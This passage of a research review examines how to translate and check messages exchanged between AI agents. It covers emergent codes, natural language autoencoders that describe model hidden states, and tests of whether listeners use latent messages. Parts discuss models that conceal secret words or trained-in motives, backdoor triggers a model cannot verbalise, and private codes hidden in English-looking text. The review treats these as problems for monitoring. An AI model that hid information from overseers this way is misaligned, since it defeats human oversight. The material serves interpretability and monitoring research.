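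Despite the noise result, the messages may still carry information about concepts when the pictures are real. Agents trained on different photographs of the same concept won 83 percent of rounds in that version of the game, so the listener must have received information about something that two pictures of a beaver have in common. It could have been the concept, or just a typical colour or texture. Only 19 of 100 training runs in this version reached a reward of 80 percent.

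Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped the target within each pair of noise inputs, and the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 percent of pairs. They take this as a sign that the speaker compares the two inputs instead of describing one. If so, a gloss like "a beaver" has the wrong form, and something like "the one with more of a certain property" would be closer. But a speaker that described each input separately would also have to use different symbols for the two targets to win the game, so the swap alone is weak evidence.

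*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) gives a general reason to expect such codes. Agents can win by computing a hash, a short label derived mechanically from an image's low-level content, perhaps even its pixels. The hash identifies the image without describing what it shows. In the paper's game, the listener picks the target from 128 images, so a 7-bit label is enough to identify it.

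Changing the game can remove some shortcuts. In UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a blog post on messages between neural networks, a speaker had to convey a rule such as "select purple circles". It could have sent the positions of the right objects instead, so the experimenters shuffled the objects before showing them to the listener. The pair still reached 99.56 percent accuracy. Shuffling blocks only that shortcut, and any others would have to be identified and blocked separately.

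### Translation without paired examples

The 2017 translator relied on people and agents playing the same games. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement by using unsupervised machine translation, which learns from texts in two languages without matched sentence pairs. Their agents played reference games with about 117,000 everyday photographs and sent messages of six symbols from a set of 64. The translation system started from a model trained on English, then learned from the recorded messages and a collection of English photo captions, partly by translating back and forth and trying to recover the original.

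Levy and colleagues varied the distractors and scored the translations against human-written captions of the target photograph. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The CLIP score measures how well a text matches the image itself, according to a model trained on images and text. The accuracy is for ten candidates, and the entropy values appear to be in bits.

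| Distractors | Agents' accuracy | Message entropy | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 80.2% | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Different categories | 78.4% | 7.7 | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Same broad category, such as animals | 77.4% | 9.3 | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Random photographs, untrained agents | 13.6% | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.151 |

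All the trained codes scored well above the untrained baseline, so the translations do reflect something in the messages. But even the best translations cover less than a third of the distance from the baseline to the CLIP score of real captions, which is 0.29. Levy and colleagues found that the translations usually captured the main objects but not all the fine details, and sometimes added details that were not in the picture. For a photograph of a white table with a laptop and another monitor, the translation was "A table with a laptop and a mouse."

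These scores don't measure whether a translation omits a distinction in the message, because they compare the translation with a caption instead. A caption may mention things the agents never communicated, and it usually won't mention the low-level features, such as camera angle or background, that Levy and colleagues suspect the agents used to tell one giraffe from another. A translator that captured such a feature would get no credit for it. The richest codes, from the game with distractors in the same broad category, had the lowest BLEU. The translator may have missed more of their content, or that content may have been further from what captions describe.

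The entropy figures also limit how much detail the translations can accurately give. A code with 6.8 to 9.3 bits of entropy is equivalent to between about 110 and 620 equally likely messages, but there are many thousands of photographs. Each message must therefore cover many different pictures on average, and a ten-word sentence about one of them is likely to include details that don't hold for the rest. In the game with random distractors, one published translation describes a skateboarder jumping on a ramp and another describes a person in a blue shirt holding a phone, although the two messages differ in a single symbol. The shirt in the second photograph was black according to its caption, and the message may not have specified a colour.

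A small classification test by Levy and colleagues comes closer to measuring precision. They used only photographs with a single labelled concept and checked which broad categories each message covered. One category accounted for more than half of the photographs in 67 percent of messages, but for more than 90 percent of the photographs in only 23 percent of messages. So for about three-quarters of the messages, a gloss naming one broad category would be wrong for at least a tenth of the photographs.

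Levy and colleagues also ran the system on Chinese captions, where people can judge the translations directly. It scored 5.65 on BLEU, close to its scores on the invented codes, which they see as support for their method. One Chinese caption described two zebras strolling on grassland, and the system translated it as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The system had only about 30,000 Chinese captions to learn from, but the example shows that a fluent translation can get the main object wrong at this level of BLEU. A reader could not have caught the error from a message in an invented code.

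### Testing a translation with the original listener

Levy and colleagues propose a better check for future work, in which the system would translate a message into English and back into the code, and the original listener would use the result. If the listener then picks the target less often than with the original message, the round trip has lost something the listener needed. This test compares the English translation with the message's effect on the listener, so it doesn't depend on captions. With carefully chosen distractors, it could also detect the loss of a particular detail.

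However, a round trip may fail because of errors in translating the English back into vectors. In the 2017 colour game, the agents' listener always chose correctly when it received its partner's vectors, but only 73 percent of the time when the researchers translated people's colour names into vectors. A round trip can also succeed when the translator always swaps "urgent" and "not urgent", because it could swap them again when translating back. So this test also needs a separate reader who takes the English at face value.

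Experimenters can also test translation methods on a code whose dictionary they know. In *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025), agents moved around a grid towards a goal, and the experimenters assigned each goal location an arbitrary message. They trained a decoder to infer the state from messages and actions, and could check every prediction against the true dictionary. Even when the decoder was wrong, it had learned some of the similarity in meaning between messages. To test a proposed score for translations, an experimenter could delete a distinction from the English side of the dictionary and check whether the score falls. However, a code with one message per location is far simpler than the codes agents invent, so a method that passes this test may still fail on those.

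Other researchers avoid the problem by designing messages that people can decode. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), agents in a combat game exchange long vectors that an algorithm breaks down into pairs of attributes and values. A program turns the pairs into sentences such as "I can not see Enemy_0" and reports each visible ally's health and relative position as ranges. If the algorithm recovers every pair, the English omits nothing that the designers encoded. Because the designers choose the attributes in advance, they do not need to discover X.

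Vision-language models offer another source of glosses because they can write down the language they invent. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks a model to invent a language and use it to describe a target picture. In one version, the listener receives the speaker's explanation of the language. A person could play the listener with the same explanation, and the difference between the person's score and the model listener's would measure how much the explanation leaves out for a human reader. This comparison works because the researchers know which picture is the target and choose the alternatives.

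## Rebuilding a model's internal state from its English description

In a small game, experimenters know what the speaker saw, but nobody has a comparable record of what a large language model's hidden states contain. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can test a description of a hidden state without such a record. One model describes the hidden state in English, and a second model tries to rebuild it from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain much of what sets that hidden state apart from others.

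The method comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied it to hidden states that a model computes while processing ordinary text. These hidden states were not messages between agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about latent messages.

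### How the two models learn

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, whose hidden states the researchers want to read. The researchers give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and they insert the hidden state in place of one word. The verbaliser answers with four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the hidden state came from, which is about two-thirds of the way through the Claude models. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its last hidden state into an estimate of the original.

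Training has two stages:

1. A Claude model reads snippets of text that stop at random points, and lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the hidden state at the point where the snippet stops, and the reconstructor learns to predict the hidden state from the list.
2. The two models then train together, without the lists. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each hidden state, the reconstructor rebuilds the hidden state from each one, and reinforcement learning favours the descriptions that led to smaller errors. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to reduce its errors on the same descriptions.

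Minimizing the rebuilding error doesn't by itself keep the text readable. In early experiments without the first stage, the text in some runs became garbled even as the rebuilt vectors got closer to the originals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable with the first stage and a penalty for drifting from the style that stage teaches.

### The fraction of variance explained

Let h be the original hidden state, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average hidden state. The score is

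FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. A reconstructor that ignores the description and always answers with the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 first, so the score ignores any information in a vector's length.

The first stage of training typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the second stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by roughly the same amount.

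### What the missing 20 to 40 percent can mean

Variance depends on how large a difference is and bits do not, so a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 does not mean that the description keeps 70 percent of the information. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, one for place (north, south, east or west) and one for urgency (urgent or not urgent). Opposite meanings have opposite vectors, and all eight combinations are equally likely, so the state carries three bits. If the place vector is three times as long as the urgency vector, it accounts for 90 percent of the variance. "Go north" then has an FVE of 0.9, although it omits one of the three bits. If the urgency vector is three times as long instead, the same description has an FVE of 0.1 and still keeps two of the three bits.

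Fraction of variance explained (FVE) can be converted into bits only under strong assumptions. Reaching an FVE of 0.7 takes at least 0.87 bits for a single normally distributed number, and about 3,500 bits for 4,000 independent ones with equal variance. Real hidden states fit neither case, and even a valid conversion would not identify the missing content.

The measured FVE is a lower bound on the share of variance that the description accounts for. The best possible reconstructor would output the average of all hidden states that would receive the same description, and a real one does worse. Some of the unexplained variance may therefore come from the reconstructor rather than the description. It may also include noise and other variation that doesn't affect what the model does next.

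Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a model cannot put some of its information into words. In their example, a model with a hidden backdoor may be unable to state the trigger phrase even when other tools can detect it. Such an omission could matter a great deal but hardly affect the FVE.

A higher FVE also doesn't guarantee a more useful description. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for the smaller Claude models Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions revealed. The three target models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives better evidence because it follows NLAs for one model, Qwen3-8B, through training. Every test score improved over the first 100 training steps. After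 that, the descriptions became less useful for dating passages from old books and for naming the technique behind an answer to a maths problem, although the rebuilt vectors kept improving.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser leaves out facts that help little with rebuilding the hidden state to make room for facts that help more. They also consider that the hidden state may not contain the missing information, or that the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet. Only information in the hidden state counts towards the omission loss. The hidden state may not contain a blog author's age, for example, since neither longer training nor a better NLA made the descriptions reveal more about it.

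Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similarly ambiguous result. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 percent during training. They suggest that the hidden state may lack the relevant information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words. A predictor trained directly on the hidden states could help distinguish these explanations, as it could when a gloss fails to report an invented fact.

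Descriptions that omit a lot can still help a reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a book's historical period, a blogger's age group and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it did better with descriptions of a few of its own hidden states than with the document. The descriptions increased what Xu and colleagues call usable information for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B when each had only the document.

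### Checks for hidden coding

Two models trained together could develop a private code, as agents do in communication games. The description might look like ordinary English while the reconstructor relies on the choice of synonyms or the order of passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by altering the descriptions and measuring the FVE again.

| Change to the description | Effect on FVE |
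|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | Small drop |
| Shuffle the order of its passages | Small drop |
| Translate it into French | Small drop |
| Remove contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
| Summarise it in two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

The last two changes remove content, so a large drop from them isn't evidence of hidden coding. The drops from changes that preserve meaning did not grow during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of hidden coding. An independent test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* supports this conclusion. An outside model reworded descriptions from an NLA that others had released for a Qwen model, and this did only 2.1 percent as much damage as substituting the description of a different conversation.

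Paraphrasing reveals codes that depend on wording, but it can miss codes made of false statements. If the verbaliser always swapped "urgent" and "not urgent", the reconstructor would learn to swap them back, and neither the FVE nor translating the description into French would reveal the error.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small models that read stories and marketplace descriptions. These texts were built from templates, so their true content was always known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser made false statements that the reconstructor depended on. In one case, the code used a detail the small model had not yet read, so the hidden state could not have contained it.

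Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately. For the details where a code had developed, the share of claims that affected the rebuilt vector fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still affected it, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. The experiment further supports measuring misstatement with a separate reader.

The reconstructor's scores are also unreliable for descriptions from other sources. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reconstructor labels that other methods had written for individual directions in a model's internal space. The rebuilt vectors almost always scored very badly. They call the experiment unscientific and suspect a conceptual error in their method, but the result is a reason not to rank translators by the FVE that one translator's reconstructor gives them.

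### False details and reliable themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text to measure how often its descriptions are wrong. A smaller Claude model extracted each description's claims about the text and judged whether the text supported them. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

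The descriptions' claims about a text's themes were more reliable than their claims about details such as names and quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings with other methods. People can check claims about a text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

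Themes alone can help an investigator. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI agent tried to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a Claude model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one.

Rebuilding provides only a weak check on whether an individual claim is true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim, but both patterns were noisy.

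*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used the reconstructor to compare two descriptions of a hidden state by checking which one produced the closer rebuilt vector. The correct description did so in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When it was compared with a copy of itself in which one claim had been made false, it produced the closer vector only 60.2 percent of the time across 35 cases. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is compatible with guessing. The second test also depends on the original description being true, and NLAs often invent details, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims.

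Dingeto ran a larger test on a released Qwen NLA whose rebuilt hidden states scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When he changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative, the rebuilt vector became noticeably worse for about 2 percent of them. The test misses many claims that do matter, so the true share is higher, but most specific claims seem to contribute little to the score. The score stayed high when he paraphrased the descriptions but collapsed when he masked their content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject.

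*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify a hidden state without describing it correctly. A description that names the wrong Korean king can still lead the reconstructor to the right region of the vector space, because hidden states for texts about Korean kings are similar. FVE measures the distance between vectors, so it does not directly penalize the wrong name.

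When measuring what a gloss loses, it matters whether the hidden state ever contained the correct detail. Dingeto trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the hidden state directly. Their accuracy, corrected for chance, was about 6 percent for specific facts and about 18 percent for the general subject. Many of the facts were apparently not in the hidden state, at least not in a form a linear probe could read, so the invented details do not replace anything it contained.

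In Dingeto's template experiments, the verbaliser also failed to report information that the vector contained. For some details of the marketplace descriptions, a probe could recover the right value 55 to 72 percent of the time, but the verbaliser stated it correctly only 15 to 26 percent. That gap is evidence that the gloss loses information, and an FVE for the whole vector would not show this loss.

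Training can reduce false claims, but it may also make the descriptions less complete. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase that rewarded claims a language model could verify and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, with little damage to most other scores. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

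Editing a description gives some evidence that its content matters to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the related words, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld point out that in a similar experiment with rewards, the added vector may work much like a new instruction. The couplet experiment shows that the hidden state affects the rhyme, but it doesn't establish every claim in the description.

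### How many features survive ordinary text

An NLA's two models are trained to preserve the hidden state, but agents that write to each other in English are not. *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to measure how much information their text loses. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. People can often interpret a feature, for example as a place name or a grammatical pattern.

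Wenzel passed information through text and compared the features before and after. About 88 percent of the original features had disappeared, and different ones had taken their place. Probes he trained to tell concepts apart reached 99.4 percent accuracy on a sparse code 28 times smaller than the full hidden states, but only 80.4 percent on the text channel. Yet on tasks involving concepts in several languages, agents that exchanged hidden states never did better than agents that exchanged text, and adding hidden-state features to the text did not help. Wenzel had expected hidden states to carry more than text can express, but he concluded that the lost features mostly or completely encode surface form, such as word choice, rather than meaning the tasks require.

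The 88 percent figure is compatible with that conclusion but gives it little support, because it counts strong and weak features equally. Suppose a hidden state has 100 active features at right angles to one another, and 12 of them are five times as strong as the rest. If only those 12 survive, 88 percent of the features are lost, but the survivors account for 77 percent of the vector's squared length. A reconstruction can therefore lose most features and still have an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, although the 88 percent and FVE figures come from different models and methods.

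Features also change when the meaning changes very little. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) placed adjectives in front of a noun and measured the share of the noun's features that disappeared. This share rose with the number of adjectives and levelled off at around 50 percent in the deeper layers. We can't subtract it from Wenzel's 88 percent because the measurements differ. A better baseline would be the share of features that disappear when a model reads a paraphrase of the same message. If that were also close to 88 percent, we could learn almost nothing about lost meaning from Wenzel's figure.

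The probe accuracies are harder to reconcile with Wenzel's conclusion. The probes had to distinguish concepts, so their accuracy should have fallen very little if the text had lost only surface form. If each probe chose between two equally likely concepts, 99.4 percent accuracy would mean that its input carried at least 0.95 bits about the concept. If the text probe also made the best possible use of the text, its 80.4 percent accuracy would mean that the text carried at most 0.61 bits, a loss of at least 0.34 bits.

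One explanation is that the concepts in the experiment also differed in wording, so the probes could distinguish them by surface form. Another is that the text contained the concept but the probe detected it less accurately. The text may also have lost some meaning that the tasks didn't require.

The tasks cannot distinguish between these explanations, because preserving information they never required would not improve the results. Wenzel calls for deeper tasks with more complex concepts. The listener may also have been unable to use what it received. Wenzel had to convert one model's internal space into the other's to pass hidden states between different models, and he attributes a penalty of 3 to 10 percentage points to this linear conversion. A penalty of that size could hide a small advantage of hidden states over text.

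Even features that encode surface form can affect a model's output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied features that respond to a single vocabulary item, which are about as close to pure surface form as features get. These features were concentrated in the early layers, and switching them off often lowered the model's output scores by a statistically significant amount. When a listener has to copy a file or variable name exactly, the surface form is part of the message's meaning. Wenzel's conclusion is therefore more plausible for tasks about concepts than for tasks like writing code.

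Other comparisons of hidden states with text have produced conflicting results. Zou and colleagues found that latent messages improved accuracy over text, and Ramesh and Li, in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, report improvements of up to 27 percent on coordination games and reasoning tests, with less than a quarter of the computation. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* tested the system of Zou and colleagues and reports results closer to Wenzel's. Latent messages improved code writing over a single agent, but text messages improved it substantially more. On maths and science, removing the transfer between agents did not reduce performance.

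These studies compare the performance of whole systems, so none of them directly replicates Wenzel's measurement of lost features. A latent system can outperform a text-based one because the speaker's short text omits things that English could easily have expressed. It can also do worse despite carrying more information, if the listener can't use the extra information. Information loss has to be measured on the messages themselves, and task accuracy then shows whether the loss matters for that task.

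### When the findings apply to agents' messages

An NLA describes one vector from one layer of one model. If a latent message is a single hidden state from that layer, the FVE and the checks for false claims apply almost unchanged. Most latent messages are larger or come from elsewhere, which affects what a gloss can miss.

*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) studies messages with 1,026 positions of 512 numbers each. At up to 500 tokens per position, an NLA could use half a million tokens to describe one such message. Averaging positions before describing them shortens the description but loses some kinds of content. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with models that were hiding a secret word. They found that the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, and the more positions they averaged, the less often the description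 revealed it. Signs that a model had made up a fact were spread over a longer stretch of text, so averaging helped until it covered more than that stretch.

Some messages consist of a KV cache, which covers every layer, but an NLA trained on one layer can miss information that is clearer in others. For six of the secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA was more likely to reveal the word when given a hidden state from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on. A version that received 28 layers at once also did better on these words. However, its reconstructor still rebuilt only one layer, so its FVE would not reflect information the description omitted from the other 27.

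The NLAs were trained on hidden states from a model processing text. In the system of Zou and colleagues, agents feed hidden states back into themselves many times before sending anything, which may produce vectors unlike any in the NLA's training. NLAs do seem to handle small changes to a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model, although they did not study it carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models that had learned to conceal a word and subtracted the original model's hidden states from theirs. The NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most of the models.

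Channels that agents learn for a particular task are a harder case. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) found no detectable benefit from reusing a learned channel on a different task without retraining. If a channel's code doesn't carry over to another task even for the agents that learned it, an NLA that never saw the channel is unlikely to read it correctly. Measuring the FVE on a sample of the actual messages is an easy first check. A low value means the NLA's descriptions or its reconstructor don't fit these messages. If the value is high, the descriptions identify the messages but may still be false.

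The usual FVE counts information the listener already has. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that simple classifiers could identify the task and each agent's role almost perfectly from hidden states in a four-agent system. If differences between tasks accounted for 60 percent of the variance in a set of messages, a gloss that named only the task would have an FVE of 0.6 but tell the listener nothing new. Replacing the overall average h̄ in the formula with the average for messages from the same task and role corrects this, lowering the gloss's FVE to 0.

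The reconstructor also makes it easier to run the round-trip test that Levy and colleagues proposed for invented codes, because it can turn an English description back into a vector for the listener. If the listener needs the message to do the task, and performs about as well with the reconstructed vector as with the original, then the description kept what the listener needed for that task.

As with invented codes, a drop in performance may only mean that the translation back into a vector failed. In the rhyme experiment, fully replacing Opus 4.6's hidden state with one rebuilt from the "mouse" description did not change the rhyme. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

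## Which parts of a latent message the listener uses

A latent message can contain much that its listener ignores. A cache, for example, has an entry for every token the speaker read, including the speaker's instructions, but the listener may act on only one fact in it, or on none. A gloss that leaves out only the ignored parts has some omission loss, but someone reading it can still predict what the listener will do. A gloss that describes the ignored parts in detail but leaves out the fact the listener uses may have a smaller omission loss and be useless for that prediction.

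The parts of a message that the listener ignores still matter for some purposes. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, mention a design in which hospital agents keep patient records to themselves and exchange compressed caches. A record that leaks into a cache is a problem even if the receiving agent never uses it. A supervisor therefore needs the omission loss about the speaker's state to know what the speaker disclosed, and a different measure to know why the listener acted.

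### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or its next action. It shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than a message of all zeros would.

Signalling and listening can each occur without the other. If the speaker reports urgency accurately but the listener hurries on every trip, there is signalling about urgency but no listening. If the speaker sends random symbols and the listener hurries whenever it receives a 7, there is listening but no signalling. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) concludes that signalling doesn't guarantee communication, because a listener may ignore even very informative messages. The omission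 loss about X measures only what the speaker's signals contain.

The definition of positive listening is also a relatively weak demand, as *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) notes. A listener satisfies it if one message in a thousand slightly alters its behaviour. The comparison with zeros also can't show whether the listener responds to the content of a message or just to receiving one.

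Rare events also make it hard to measure how strongly a listener responds to messages. In the experiments of *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents were rewarded for influencing other agents' actions. An agent's influence exceeded its average in less than 10 percent of time steps, apparently because listeners paid attention only when it benefited them. A gloss could therefore be accurate at most time steps but inaccurate at the few when the listener was paying attention.

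*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. In a predator and prey game, continuous messages gave the best predictions, and strings of bits were close behind. But a message can predict an action without causing it. If both agents see the prey, the speaker's message about it will predict the listener's next move even if the listener ignores every message. To find out what the listener uses, an experimenter has to change the message and keep everything else the same.

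### Replacing one message with another

The simplest change is to remove the message, which shows whether the message matters at all. Replacing it with zeros or random numbers gives the listener an input unlike any it normally processes, so accuracy may drop only because the unfamiliar input disrupts the listener. The mismatched-message control, used earlier to test translators, avoids this problem by giving the listener a well-formed message from a different question.

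*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* applies all of these controls to science questions with eight possible answers, where each of two agents had one of the two facts needed. The listener answered 72.6 percent correctly without a message, 80.8 percent with the right message and 46.8 percent with a mismatched one. Because a mismatched message lowered accuracy below the no-message level, the listener must have been using the content.

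A more precise version replaces one fact on the speaker's side. In a simpler task with invented lookup facts, the listener then gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9 percent of examples. The same procedure could test a gloss. If the listener's answer changes to fit the new fact but the gloss stays the same, the gloss omits something the listener used.

Timing also affected whether the listener could use a message. On the science questions, a single exchange just before the answer gave 87.8 percent correct, better than four earlier exchanges. In another task, one agent knew which table entry it needed and the other had the table. The agents succeeded every time with repeated exchanges, but only 10.8 percent of the time with one late exchange, because the agent with the table learned too late which entry to look up.

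### When the listener needs the message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested LatentMAS, Zou and colleagues' system in which agents pass on their whole cache. They built a task that the listener could not do alone. The speaker read a list of four invented names, each paired with an invented signal word. The listener saw one of the signal words and had to choose the matching name from four options.

With Qwen3-8B as the model, the listener answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the speaker had read a list of the same form that did not contain the answer, accuracy was 23 to 25 percent, about the same as guessing. When the listener received the cache from a different question, accuracy was 11 percent because about 64 percent of its answers matched that question's list, which shows that it was reading the cache.

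If the four options are equally likely to be correct, the cache supplies the 2 bits that the listener needs. The gloss "a list of invented names and their signal words" is true but supplies none of them. A gloss that gave two of the four pairs would settle half of the questions and narrow the others to two names, so the listener would still lack 0.5 bits on average. The descriptions from natural language autoencoders were more reliable about themes than about names, so they would probably lose the pairs of names and signal words that this listener used.

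The result held when the experimenters wrote the pairs into short prose paragraphs, and it held for three of the four other models they tried. The fourth, Mistral-Nemo-12B, answered 84 to 86 percent of the questions correctly from the cache, but almost all of them correctly when the list was in its own prompt.

Cheng and colleagues tested two other released systems on the same task. KVComm passes on only some layers of the cache, here 11 of 36. C2C uses a learned converter to turn one model's cache into another's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs with Qwen3-8B as the listener.

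| System | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Cache without the answer | Zeroed cache | List in the listener's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100 | 11 | 24 | 2 | 100 |
| KVComm | 32 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 100 |
| C2C | 23 | 23 | 21 | 6 | 100 |

KVComm transferred some of the private facts, but C2C had no detectable transfer. C2C's listener did worse when its cache was replaced with zeros than with any real cache, so the cache had some effect, but it made no difference whose cache it was. A gloss of the C2C speaker's original cache could list all four pairs correctly, with no omission loss, and still describe facts that had no detectable effect on the listener.

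Cheng and colleagues tested one released version of each system. C2C's developers had published only one data point for this pair of models, so the result doesn't contradict the gains they reported elsewhere. KVComm had some advantage because its choice of layers was tuned on the same kind of task.

### When the listener could manage alone

Standard benchmarks give the listener the whole question, so it may not need the speaker. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on GSM8K (school maths problems), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Across seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark, the right cache scored between 0.44 points worse and 1.52 points better than a mismatched cache.

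All seven differences were statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 2.8 points, the average gain that Zou and colleagues reported for LatentMAS over agents that communicate in text. That margin is fairly generous, and only two of the seven would pass with a margin of 1 point. The 1.52-point advantage for the smallest model on GSM8K was statistically detectable. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the experiment detected no advantage but could not establish equivalence.

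Matching answers don't explain why the mismatched caches did so well, since only 7 of the 500 on GSM8K came from a question with the same answer. Replacing the cache with random numbers reduced accuracy to below 2 percent on every benchmark, so the listeners were processing what they received.

On MedQA, the cache had a large effect on accuracy, but little of it depended on the cache's content. The listener answered 75.2 percent of questions correctly with the right cache, 74.8 percent with a mismatched one, 64.2 percent with none and 60.5 percent with zeros. The right cache beat zeros by 14.7 points, but only 0.4 of those points depended on receiving the right cache. Another 10.6 came from having any real cache, and the other 3.7 came from zeros being worse than no cache. Part of the 10.6-point gain was due to formatting. The scoring program couldn't read 554 of 2,500 answers when the listener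 had no cache, compared with 34 when it had the right one.

Receiving a cache could also make the listener less accurate. The smallest model answered 95.6 percent of ARC-Challenge questions correctly without a cache, but 88.3 percent with the right one. Even a gloss that described this cache perfectly would not explain why the listener got worse.

### Five measures and opposing effects

Zhang and Emu also tested LatentMAS, with five measures that separate the steps from signalling to a useful contribution:

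| Measure | What it compares | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the speaker's own answer was right | Information in the message |
| Positive listening | The listener's predictions with the message and with none | A response to having a message |
| Causal influence of communication | The listener's predictions with the real message and a mismatched one | A response to this message's content |
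| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the real message and a mismatched one | Whether that response helps |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the speaker's message and one the listener generated for itself | Whether a separate speaker helps |

The effect of the message on accuracy is the effect of receiving a mismatched message instead of none, plus the content-attributable gain. On GSM8K, a mismatched message lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.17 points and the right content recovered 5.17 of them, so the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a net loss of 1.00 point.

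| Benchmark and model | Questions × runs | Total effect | Mismatched message instead of none | Real message instead of mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
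| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

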